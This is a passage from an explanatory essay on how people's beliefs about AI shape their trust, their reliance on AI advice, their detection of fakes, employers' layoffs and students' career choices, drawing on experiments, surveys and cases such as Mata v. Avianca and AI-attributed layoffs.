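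Across thirteen experiments in *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that participants placed less trust in people who disclosed their use of AI than in people who said nothing about it. This gives honest users a reason to keep quiet, and as more of them do, readers have more reason to suspect everyone.

Some of this suspicion is reasonable, since someone who receives a letter of condolence may care whether the sender took the trouble to write it. When the suspicion is wrong, however, the sender loses the reader's trust and can rarely prove that they wrote the text themselves. Jerry Falade lost his book deal although nobody had publicly established that he had used AI.

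### How much doubt good fakes justify

People arguably should be more doubtful now that fakes are good and cheap to make. Recent tests confirm that they are good. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), an estimated 118 student volunteers judged silent five-second clips of people speaking. They caught only 52.6% of the videos that recent models had generated from scratch and accepted 76.0% of the real ones. Their discernment, the share of fakes they caught minus the share of real videos they rejected, was 28.6 points, compared with 50 points for an established collection of face swaps and similar manipulations.

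Clips from one freely available model, which animated each one from the first frame of a real video, were even harder to identify. Participants called these clips fake 25.2% of the time and genuine clips fake 24.0% of the time, so for practical purposes they could not tell the two apart.

Other tests from 2026 had equally poor results. The 225 people in *Reality Perception Gap*, including 13 AI specialists, caught 44.5% of manipulated clips and accepted 66.9% of real ones. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people caught 43% of videos generated from a text description and accepted 64% of real footage. They often mistook real nature scenes for AI. They caught 79% of videos animated from a still image, but the hardest videos in the test by Shykula and colleagues were of that type, so detection rates evidently depend a great deal on the model and the scene.

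To see how much extra doubt this justifies, let *s* be the share of fakes among the videos someone sees, *m* the share of fakes she accepts, and *r* the share of real videos she accepts. When a video looks real to her, the chance that it is fake is

*s* × *m* / (*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *r*).

The table applies this to the results from Shykula and colleagues, and to fakes that nobody can tell from real videos.

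| Share of fakes | Older manipulations | Recent generated videos | Indistinguishable fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 5% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 50% |

Better fakes justify more doubt, but only up to the share of videos that are fake. If 5% of videos are fake, a viewer who can't tell them from real ones would still be perfectly calibrated if she gave every video a 95% chance of being real. The cost of making fakes matters more here than their quality, because lower costs can raise the share of videos that are fake.

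As with police body-camera footage, that share depends on the source. Van der Meer and colleagues cite research from before the current generation of AI tools in which misinformation made up less than 1% of people's news diets, far below Hany Farid's estimate for what large audiences see online. An anonymous clip on social media deserves more doubt than it did in 2020, but a warning that anything could be fake doesn't help people tell it apart from footage that a newspaper has checked.

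Looking harder for fakes is a poor response when fakes are rare. Half of the clips in the test by Shykula and colleagues were fake, and participants' answers came close to an even split, although they did not know the proportion. If they judged 1,000 videos, 50 of them fake, in the same way, they would call about 254 fake, including 228 genuine ones. They would probably be less suspicious at home, where nobody is asking them to look for fakes, so this estimate is likely to overstate the errors in ordinary viewing.

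### Training, fact checks and provenance

Training can improve discernment, at least for a while. In 2024, Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each judged 40 images, took a 30-minute lesson from an expert, and then judged 40 more. Half of the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so the researchers could compare judgements of the same images with and without training.

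Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Unusually, most of the gain came from real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. It rose by 4 points on AI images, which could be chance. Together, these gains amount to an improvement of about 18 points in discernment. The gain on real images may be partly because the lesson included real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, so analysts learned not to treat every flaw as a sign of AI.

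The result is uncertain because the study tested so few analysts. The true gain on real images could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 27.7 points. The improvement was clear only in portraits. The analysts also took the second test straight after the lesson, which taught them to look for visible mistakes, such as waxy skin and impossible objects. Better image generators will make these mistakes less often.

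Earlier training often made people more suspicious of real images. Kamali and colleagues describe lessons on AI-made faces that improved detection of fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5, so discernment rose by about 15 points. When fakes are rare, better discernment can still mean more mistakes. Among 1,000 images with 50 fakes, people with this training would catch ten more fakes but reject about 48 more genuine images. However, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips about specific visual flaws improved detection without making people more sceptical of authentic images.

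Software has not solved the problem either. The best of nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining it on clips from one newer model raised this to at least 93% for three commercial video generators, but left it at about 70% for a fourth. Retraining it on clips from a different model made it worse on average. A detector that rarely flags real videos may still not be very useful. One program in *Reality Perception Gap* accepted 99.5% of real clips but caught only 11.9% of fakes. If 50 of 1,000 videos were fake, it would flag about six fakes and five genuine videos.

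Fact checks avoid the problem of judging by eye because somebody has investigated the particular claim. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, marking false headlines as false lowered belief in them and had no significant effect on belief in true ones, which indicates better discernment. However, someone must find and check each fake first.

A provenance record identifies genuine material instead. A camera or editing program attaches a digital signature and a history of the file's creation and edits, and anyone can then check whether the file still matches that record. Courts rely on similar records of custody. Suppose 600 of the 950 genuine videos carry a valid record and none of the fakes do. If the viewers who heard the warning accept all 600 and judge the rest as before, they accept 93% of genuine videos instead of 80%, and still accept 30% of fakes, so their discernment rises from 50 points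 to about 63.

But all 50 fakes are now among the 400 videos without a record, so 12.5% of those videos are fake. A witness whose old phone creates no records would face more doubt than before, and with better reason. A valid record also doesn't rule out that the scene was staged. And viewers have to notice and understand the record, which is a lot to expect when Altay and Gilardi's participants read so much into the words "AI-generated".

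## Overreliance on systems believed to be capable

A high opinion of AI leads some people to accept its wrong answers. *Overreliance* means following a system's wrong output when using one's own judgement or checking would have been better. It is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because of positive expectations, and overreliance as the behaviour that too much trust produces. People also follow systems for other reasons, such as saving time. A tired clerk, for example, may accept a program's output despite distrusting it.

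Following a system that is sometimes wrong can be sensible. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans with a program that gets 95 of them right. Alone, she would get 80 right, including three of the five that the program gets wrong. If she always follows the program, she makes five mistakes, three of which are overreliance because she would have read those scans correctly by herself. If she always ignores it, she makes 20. She would make only two if she overruled the program on just those three scans, but she would have to know which ones they were. Her reliance is justified if she follows the program where she has good reason to think it does better than she would, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

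A wrong output does less damage to a user who doubts it, so beliefs about AI can cause harm even when the AI is in use, as with the invented quotations at Ars Technica. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

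People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Everyone had the same chatbot, but each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave measured trust rather than assigning it, so some other trait could explain part of the difference. For instance, people who scored higher on an intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers.

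These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the chatbot had to be right to improve people's scores. If it is right with probability *q*, the expected score is 71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 45.8 scored by people working alone once *q* passes about 36%. The chatbot was right about half the time, so despite overrelying on it, people who had it scored roughly 51% overall, better than people working alone.

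### Judging AI by human standards

Few users have tested a system thoroughly, so they have to guess what it can do from what they have seen. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that people judge AI much as they would judge another person, assuming that tasks that are hard for humans are hard for AI and that success on a hard task shows general ability. The paper calls this "human projection"; an earlier version called it "performance anthropomorphism".

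Inferring general ability from success or failure on a few problems works well for people. Suppose a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. A strong pupil solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 70% and 10%. By Bayes' rule, solving one hard problem raises the probability that the pupil is strong from 50% to 86%, solving one easy problem raises it to only 58%, and failing an easy problem lowers it to 14%. The same reasoning goes wrong in both directions for a system whose successes don't follow the human order of difficulty. After the system proves a difficult theorem, people who reason this way would be too confident that it can read a train timetable, and after it misreads a timetable, they would be too doubtful that it can prove the theorem.

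To test whether people reason this way about AI, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 problems from an international school maths test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. People solved 67% on average and ChatGPT solved 82%. A problem's difficulty for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

Another 911 participants, who had a financial incentive to be accurate, estimated ChatGPT's chances on particular problems, and 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Their estimates fell as the problems got harder for humans, but about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. They evidently knew that ChatGPT differed from people but underestimated how much. After seeing its result on one other problem, they raised their estimates more if it had solved a harder problem and lowered them more if it had failed an easier one, although they should have ignored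 difficulty in this set of problems.

Experience did not fully correct the mistake. In a further experiment, 117 people assigned 60 maths tasks one at a time, either to a human or to an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the tasks that were easy for people and 23% of the hard ones. The AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy tasks and AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name, appeared to type its answers and was described in the active voice, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% ended up using it for everything and 73% chose the best policy.

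This is unusually direct evidence that beliefs affect reliance, because the AI's success rates were the same in both groups. But the groups were small, with 59 and 58 people, and the second difference was barely statistically significant. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date. Current models fail fewer easy problems, so the same way of thinking will now lead to different mistakes.

### Changing only the description

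Other researchers have kept the software the same and changed what they told people about it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk with a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and then rate it. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot cared about them, another that it had no motives, and the third that it would try to deceive them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the first group and 79% of the second believed the description, but only 44% of the third did. People who had been told the chatbot was caring rated its mental health advice more highly.

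They also wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer too, while the opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative. Because the same program produced different conversations, some of the difference in ratings may reflect the replies people received. The effects were larger for a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, than for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The researchers did not measure whether anyone followed bad advice, but they warned that such descriptions could lead people to do so.

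Experiments on the *AI placebo effect* study how people's expectations or performance change when they are told that AI is helping them but it is not. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI was choosing word puzzles to suit them, in one version by watching their faces through a webcam. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told people that an AI was adjusting the pace of a task in which they identified letters flashed on a screen. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse and told them that AI was steadying the cursor.

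| Experiment | People | Expected performance with "AI" | Measured performance with "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | 369 | higher | no significant change in errors |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 100 | higher | no significant change in errors |
| Kloft and colleagues | 64 | higher | 7 milliseconds faster, 0.7 points more accurate |
| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | 5.6 out of 7, against 3.6 without | no significant change in speed or errors |

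Expectations rose every time, but performance hardly changed except in the letter task, where the gain in speed was about a third of the gain from practice. Even that may not be a placebo effect, since only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI, and believers improved no more than sceptics. The mouse experiment does not rule out such a small effect, because a study of 28 people could easily miss it.

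In the second experiment by Kosch and colleagues, participants still believed after the task that they had done better with the AI. The students with the mouse, however, reported no significant difference in effort or ease of use. Many still praised the "AI" mouse in interviews as smoother or faster, and none of the students suspected a trick.

Expectations were also hard to lower. Kloft and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress, but those participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up that measured only expectations, 46 people had to show they understood this negative description before continuing. They were less optimistic than people who could skim it, but on average they still expected to be faster with the AI.

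The placebo experiments show that a label can create a false belief about a machine, but not that the belief leads to overreliance, since the imaginary AI gave no advice to follow. Von Felten and colleagues describe more relevant earlier research, in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much of its advice they took. The "black box" experiment suggests that presentation can matter more when people decide whether to hand over a whole class of tasks.

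### Confidence in wrong answers

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how access to an AI affects people's willingness to leave a question unanswered. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

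Weak motivation was only part of the problem, as the second of these studies to offer money shows. Before every question, the researchers reminded some participants that a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. Over six questions, these people asked the AI 4.5 times on average and got 16% right, compared with 5.3 times and 11% for those with no money at stake. So some of the original reliance was probably a matter of convenience, which people gave up when mistakes cost them money. But they still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who had the same stakes and no AI.

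Under these rules, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, people without AI rated their confidence at 37.7 out of 100 on average and got 33% right, which is close to calibrated. People with AI rated theirs at 73.5 and got 17% right. If these ratings are read as probabilities, answering looked like a good bet to the typical person with AI but was a very bad one. The decision to answer was sensible given their confidence, so the harm came from the mistaken belief.

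Participants who were used to better models had some reason to hold that belief. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model, and the three stronger ones they tried often answered correctly on all but the hardest question. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as summaries now do in search engines, so participants could no longer avoid seeing it, though they could ignore it. They declined to answer just 1% of the time without stakes and 7% with them.

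Better information about a system helps only partly. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 people to estimate whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, or to delegate each case to an AI. Participants rated their own ability and the AI's before starting, and again for each case. The first ratings anchored the later ones, but people rated the AI higher on particular cases than they had in general, a pattern Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism". Telling people how well the AI did on different kinds of cases removed this pattern. But information also made people act more strongly on their case-by-case impressions, which changed what they delegated much more than it improved the results. The analysis was exploratory, so these findings need confirming.

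### Arrests, invented citations and accused students

In most of these experiments, the person who made a mistake bore its consequences, but outside the laboratory mistakes often harm someone else. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that people followed AI advice too much even when doing so hurt third parties and the advice conflicted with other information they had.

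In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-recognition software matched an image from a shop's security camera to his old driving licence photo. The match report stated that the result was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. Police then put Williams's picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the footage picked him out. Williams, who had not stolen the watches, spent about 30 hours in custody.

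The line-up could not independently check the match, because software that searches millions of photographs will nearly always find somebody who resembles the thief, and a witness who compares that person with the footage will notice the same resemblance. By January 2025, The Washington Post had identified at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after face-recognition matches. The true number may be higher, because police do not always disclose that they used the software. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, a rule that protects people even when an officer still thinks the software is infallible.

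In 2023, a lawyer in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He told the court he had not realised that the program could make cases up, and he had even asked it whether one of them was real. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. His mistaken belief about ChatGPT caused the harm, because he would have looked the cases up if he had known it could invent them.

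Later cases are harder to classify. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court cases worldwide involving AI-invented material. Lawyers had heard plenty of warnings by then, and many of those who filed invented citations were probably careless rather than misinformed. People who represented themselves had less reason to know that AI could invent citations. A citation also makes an answer look as if somebody has checked it. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Links to sources made its answers more believable, but participants felt little need to open the links.

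In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes, and he told students that they would get no credit for the work. The university later said that nobody had failed the class or been barred from graduating because of this. Like the lawyer in New York, the instructor had relied on ChatGPT's answer about its own output. Unlike a human author, who can usually recognise her own essay, ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other users. It would also answer yes when asked about texts that people had written long before it existed.

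Programs designed to detect AI writing are better suited to the job, but their users can still expect too much of them. OpenAI released a detector in early 2023 and reported that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 student essays were AI-written, it would flag 26 of those and 81 human-written ones, so about three quarters of the accused students would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy. Even a much better detector, which caught 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, would flag 99 students, nine of them innocent, so its verdict alone would be poor grounds for accusing a student of cheating.

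The errors may also affect some students more than others. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they wrongly flagged almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have changed since then, so these rates may not hold for current ones, but an overall error rate can still obscure differences between groups of students.

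### Refusing good advice

People who hear about such cases may stop using AI where it would help. Researchers use the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to ignore accurate recommendations from software. At the end of the maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose whether humans or AI would do ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. Using humans for the easy tasks and AI for the hard ones would give an expected 14.4 successes out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using AI for everything and 10.1 for refusing it altogether. Refusing the AI would therefore lose more than three times as many expected successes as overusing it, although different success rates could easily have reversed that.

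Dreyfuss and Raux also found that people reject a good system for the wrong reasons. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the mistakes were equally useless as answers, but some were of a kind that a person might make. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where in the car to install it would be a humanlike mistake, while an answer about baby food would be a stranger one. The stranger mistakes lowered trust 75% more than the humanlike ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others, and 1.3% went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3%. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful. An answer about baby food would be alarming from a human adviser, but it revealed little about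 how good the chatbot was overall.

Dreyfuss and Raux cite research in which radiologists made no better diagnoses after receiving high-quality AI predictions, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. In another experiment, described in PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, people working with an AI scored lower on a test than the AI did alone. They sometimes accepted its wrong answers and sometimes overrode its right ones, so only part of the shortfall was due to underuse. In the experiment by Shaw and Nave, people who consulted the chatbot overrode 7.3% of its correct answers, and participants didn't consult it on nearly half of the puzzles where it would have been right. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so it was not unreasonable to leave it unused.

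Some people refuse to use AI for reasons other than a low opinion of it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who work in journalism, law, medicine and public services, or who study people who do. One said that lawyers had become so cautious that it was "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for any legal work. Another objected to software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, because a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a score, which would be true even if the scores were accurate.

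## Layoffs, career choices and political withdrawal in expectation of AI

People also act on what they expect AI to do later. Employers cut staff before software can take over the work, and students avoid professions that they think will disappear. This can be prudent, because some decisions can't wait for better evidence. Someone starting ten years of medical training has to guess what the job will be like at the end. Whether acting early does harm depends mainly on how easily people can reverse the decision and who bears the consequences if the forecast is wrong.

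Suppose a firm can cut 100 jobs now or wait a year to find out whether AI can do the work. If it can, cutting now saves the firm $5 million in wages. If it can't, the firm has to rehire and win back customers, which costs $1 million more than it saved. Let *p* be the chance that the AI succeeds. Cutting now pays for the firm when

5*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means whenever *p* is above about 17%. But the workers lose a year's pay in either case, say $4 million after whatever they earn elsewhere. If the firm had to count that loss too, cutting early would pay only when *p* is above about 83%. A firm that puts the chance at 40% therefore acts sensibly for its owners and still does harm overall. If skilled staff were hard to replace and a wrong guess cost the firm $10 million, its own threshold would rise to about 67%.

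### What executives report

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) report in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential* that companies are cutting jobs because of what AI might soon do rather than what it does now. They surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. According to the press release *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), only 2% of organisations had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains.

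The "thirty times" comes from dividing 60% by 2%. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* explains that the 60% is the share of organisations that reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. But it seems to include cuts of any size, even planned ones, while the 2% includes only large cuts, so the ratio exaggerates the gap. The hiring figure is uncertain too, since *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) puts it at almost 60%, not 90%. Davenport and Srinivasan run an advisory firm that helps companies measure what AI is worth to them, so they have an interest in the finding that most companies act before measuring.

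Finance chiefs at American firms expect much smaller effects. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 of them around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, mostly through a quarterly survey that Duke University runs with two regional Federal Reserve banks. Scaled up to the whole economy, their answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026 because of AI (plausible range 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of the workforce. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7% on average, while smaller firms expected a slight increase.

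The *Internet Appendix* by Baslandze and colleagues (2026) shows that the survey asked executives to describe the roles of employees who "were (or you expect to be) replaced by AI tools". In reply, 44% described some replacement, 50% wrote that there would be none and 6% were unsure. Angelo's *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (2026), published in Fortune, stated that 44% of these finance chiefs planned some AI-related job cuts, which the survey did not ask about. A firm can replace a role without laying anyone off, by moving the person to other work or leaving a vacancy unfilled. The "9x" has a similar flaw, because it compares an expected fall in total employment with the 55,000 layoffs that employers publicly blamed on AI in 2025.

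Executives have also predicted more job cuts from AI than have happened. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), and 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. If the same fraction of those expectations came true, about 17% would report one. People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* describes another survey, of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which more than 90% of firms had seen no measurable effect on employment. These results are hard to reconcile with 60% of organisations cutting jobs in anticipation of AI, unless most of the cuts were small or executives don't count them as effects of AI.

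### When AI is only the excuse

Firms may also name AI to make ordinary layoffs sound better. In that case, belief in AI did not cause the job losses. The counterfactual test separates four kinds of layoff that news reports often lump together:

| Why the firm cuts jobs | If managers expected less of AI | Belief-driven? |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | the cut still happens | no |
| Managers expect AI to do the work soon | no cut | yes |
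| The firm wants the money to buy AI | a smaller cut or none | yes |
| Sales are down, and AI sounds better | the cut still happens | no |

Published counts cannot separate these because they rely on the reasons employers give. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found AI was the reason employers gave most often for layoffs in March and April 2026. By then, employers had attributed 49,135 layoffs to AI that year, nearly as many as in all of 2025. But that total includes cuts at firms that needed cash for AI spending, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that some companies were "AI washing" layoffs they would have made anyway.

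In *Forget Layoffs*, the research firm Gartner estimates that 79% of "AI layoffs" had nothing to do with AI, and argues that technology executives attribute cuts to AI because the stock market rewards it. That reward seems unreliable, though executives may still be hoping for it. In *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026), a business professor describes research on layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. Share prices barely moved on average, though they jumped at a few firms, such as the payments company Block. Investors have reacted more strongly to imagined layoffs, as they did to the Citrini essay that the next section covers.

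A Gartner (2026) survey of 350 executives at large companies fits both explanations. All of the companies had at least tried AI agents or other automation, and about 80% reported workforce reductions. The rate was nearly the same whether the technology had brought high returns, modest returns or losses, and Gartner concluded that layoffs do not create returns. The rates could be similar because firms were cutting jobs for other reasons, or because they acted on expectations before they knew the return. The survey had no comparison group of companies that had not tried the technology, so it can't show whether AI made reductions more common.

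But pretext probably doesn't explain all the layoffs attributed to AI. Executives have less reason to make excuses to a survey researcher than to their shareholders, and many still told Davenport and Srinivasan that they had acted in anticipation of AI. A firm can also have more than one motive. If its sales are falling, it might need to cut 100 jobs and then cut another 50 in the hope that AI will do their work, and only those 50 cuts would result from its beliefs about AI.

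Even a false excuse can do harm if employees believe it. Ma and colleagues analysed employee reviews on the website Glassdoor and found that comments about AI became sharply more negative after a company announced AI layoffs. Companies whose employees felt better about AI also tended to be more productive, but this is only a correlation. Employees at a thriving company may be happier about everything, including AI.

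### Rehiring

Some firms have reversed their cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that it had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants them back*, describes both cases and notes that nobody knows how common such reversals are.

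The available surveys suggest that rehiring is not rare among firms that attributed job cuts to AI. In a survey by the outplacement firm Careerminds, nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half, according to HCAMag. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI would rehire for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. But only a fifth of the 321 customer service leaders it surveyed had reduced staff because of AI, according to National Technology's *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* (2026). If those leaders are typical, the prediction means that about one in ten customer service departments would rehire.

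Rehiring does not prove that a firm expected too much of AI, since firms also rehire when sales recover. Klarna's admission is better evidence because the company said what its mistake was.

Even if a firm can reverse a layoff, the worker may lose the job permanently. The research company Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of AI layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower wages, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (Stan, 2026). In the example above, rehiring this way would make a wrong forecast cheaper for the firm and so encourage it to cut jobs on weaker evidence, without helping the workers it laid off.

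### Workers who expect to be replaced

Workers' expectations are much gloomier than finance chiefs'. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for the probability that they would lose their job "due to generative AI in the next two years", and the average answer was 20%. They found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

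In 2024 Americans put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13% on average, a little below the actual rate of about 16%, so it is hard to dismiss the 20% as habitual exaggeration. Fear also rose with use of AI at work, by 3.2 percentage points for each additional ten hours a week, even among people in similar occupations, so it isn't simply a reaction to headlines. People who use AI more may be learning what it can do before employers act on it. The question was about the next two years, so past layoffs can't show that the answers were wrong.

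Hartley and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who feared a layoff spent less and changed how they looked for work. People who save more as a precaution lose fairly little and can stop when the danger passes, but changing careers or leaving a degree course is harder to undo.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

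Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 medical students in Canada for a paper published in 2019. Only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. About one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI had put them off it. In Britain, Sit and colleagues (2020) found that 49% of 484 medical students were less likely to consider radiology because of AI.

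Demand for radiologists rose instead. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US radiology programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists in 2024 than it needed. AI had improved a great deal, and US regulators had approved hundreds of programs for reading scans. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, hospitals remain legally responsible for mistakes, and faster reading allows doctors to order more scans. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

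The advice probably did less damage than these shortages suggest. The number of training places limits how many radiologists a country produces, and US programmes kept filling nearly all of theirs. When one student chose another specialty, someone else usually took the place. The advice mainly harmed students who gave up work they would have preferred. If the programmes themselves had followed Hinton's advice for five years, the United States would now have roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists, and replacing them would take many years.

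### Fewer computer science students

Students may now be making a similar judgement about programming. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Business Standard reported these National Student Clearinghouse figures in October 2026. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in these programmes has fallen by 18% and graduate enrolment by 27%. The 18% figure implies a fall of about 7% in the first year, so the undergraduate decline is speeding up.

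Press reports attribute the fall in computing enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but enrolment figures don't record students' reasons for choosing other subjects. Advertised programming jobs in the United States began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, as interest rates rose and technology firms stopped the rapid hiring of the pandemic years. Foreign students make up a large share of graduate computing programmes, so stricter visa policies could explain part of the fall in graduate enrolment.

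Even students who leave because of the job market may be responding to AI indirectly. If employers hire fewer junior programmers because they expect AI to do the work, a student who sees few openings is right to worry, even if the employers are wrong about AI. Several years later, those employers may find few experienced programmers to hire and buy more AI instead. Their forecast would then look correct, as in the self-fulfilling prophecies Merton described.

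Students also turned away from computing after the dot-com crash, when many people expected programming jobs to move abroad. The number of computing degrees that US universities awarded each year fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to about 38,000 in 2009. Demand for programmers then grew for more than a decade. Today's students may be right to avoid computing, but current vacancies are a poor guide to the job market of 2030, which students who start a four-year degree in 2026 will enter.

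### Expected job losses and politics

Beliefs about AI and jobs may also affect people's attitudes to democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents thought that AI replaces more work than it creates. Those respondents were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology than the others, even after accounting for political views, attitudes to technology and social background.

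People who are unhappy with their government might also expect the worst of AI, so researchers tested for cause and effect in experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some read that AI would replace human work, and others read that it would create work. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments. AI and the job market were the same for both groups, so the difference came from what they read. However, reading that AI would create work may have raised trust, which would explain some of the difference.

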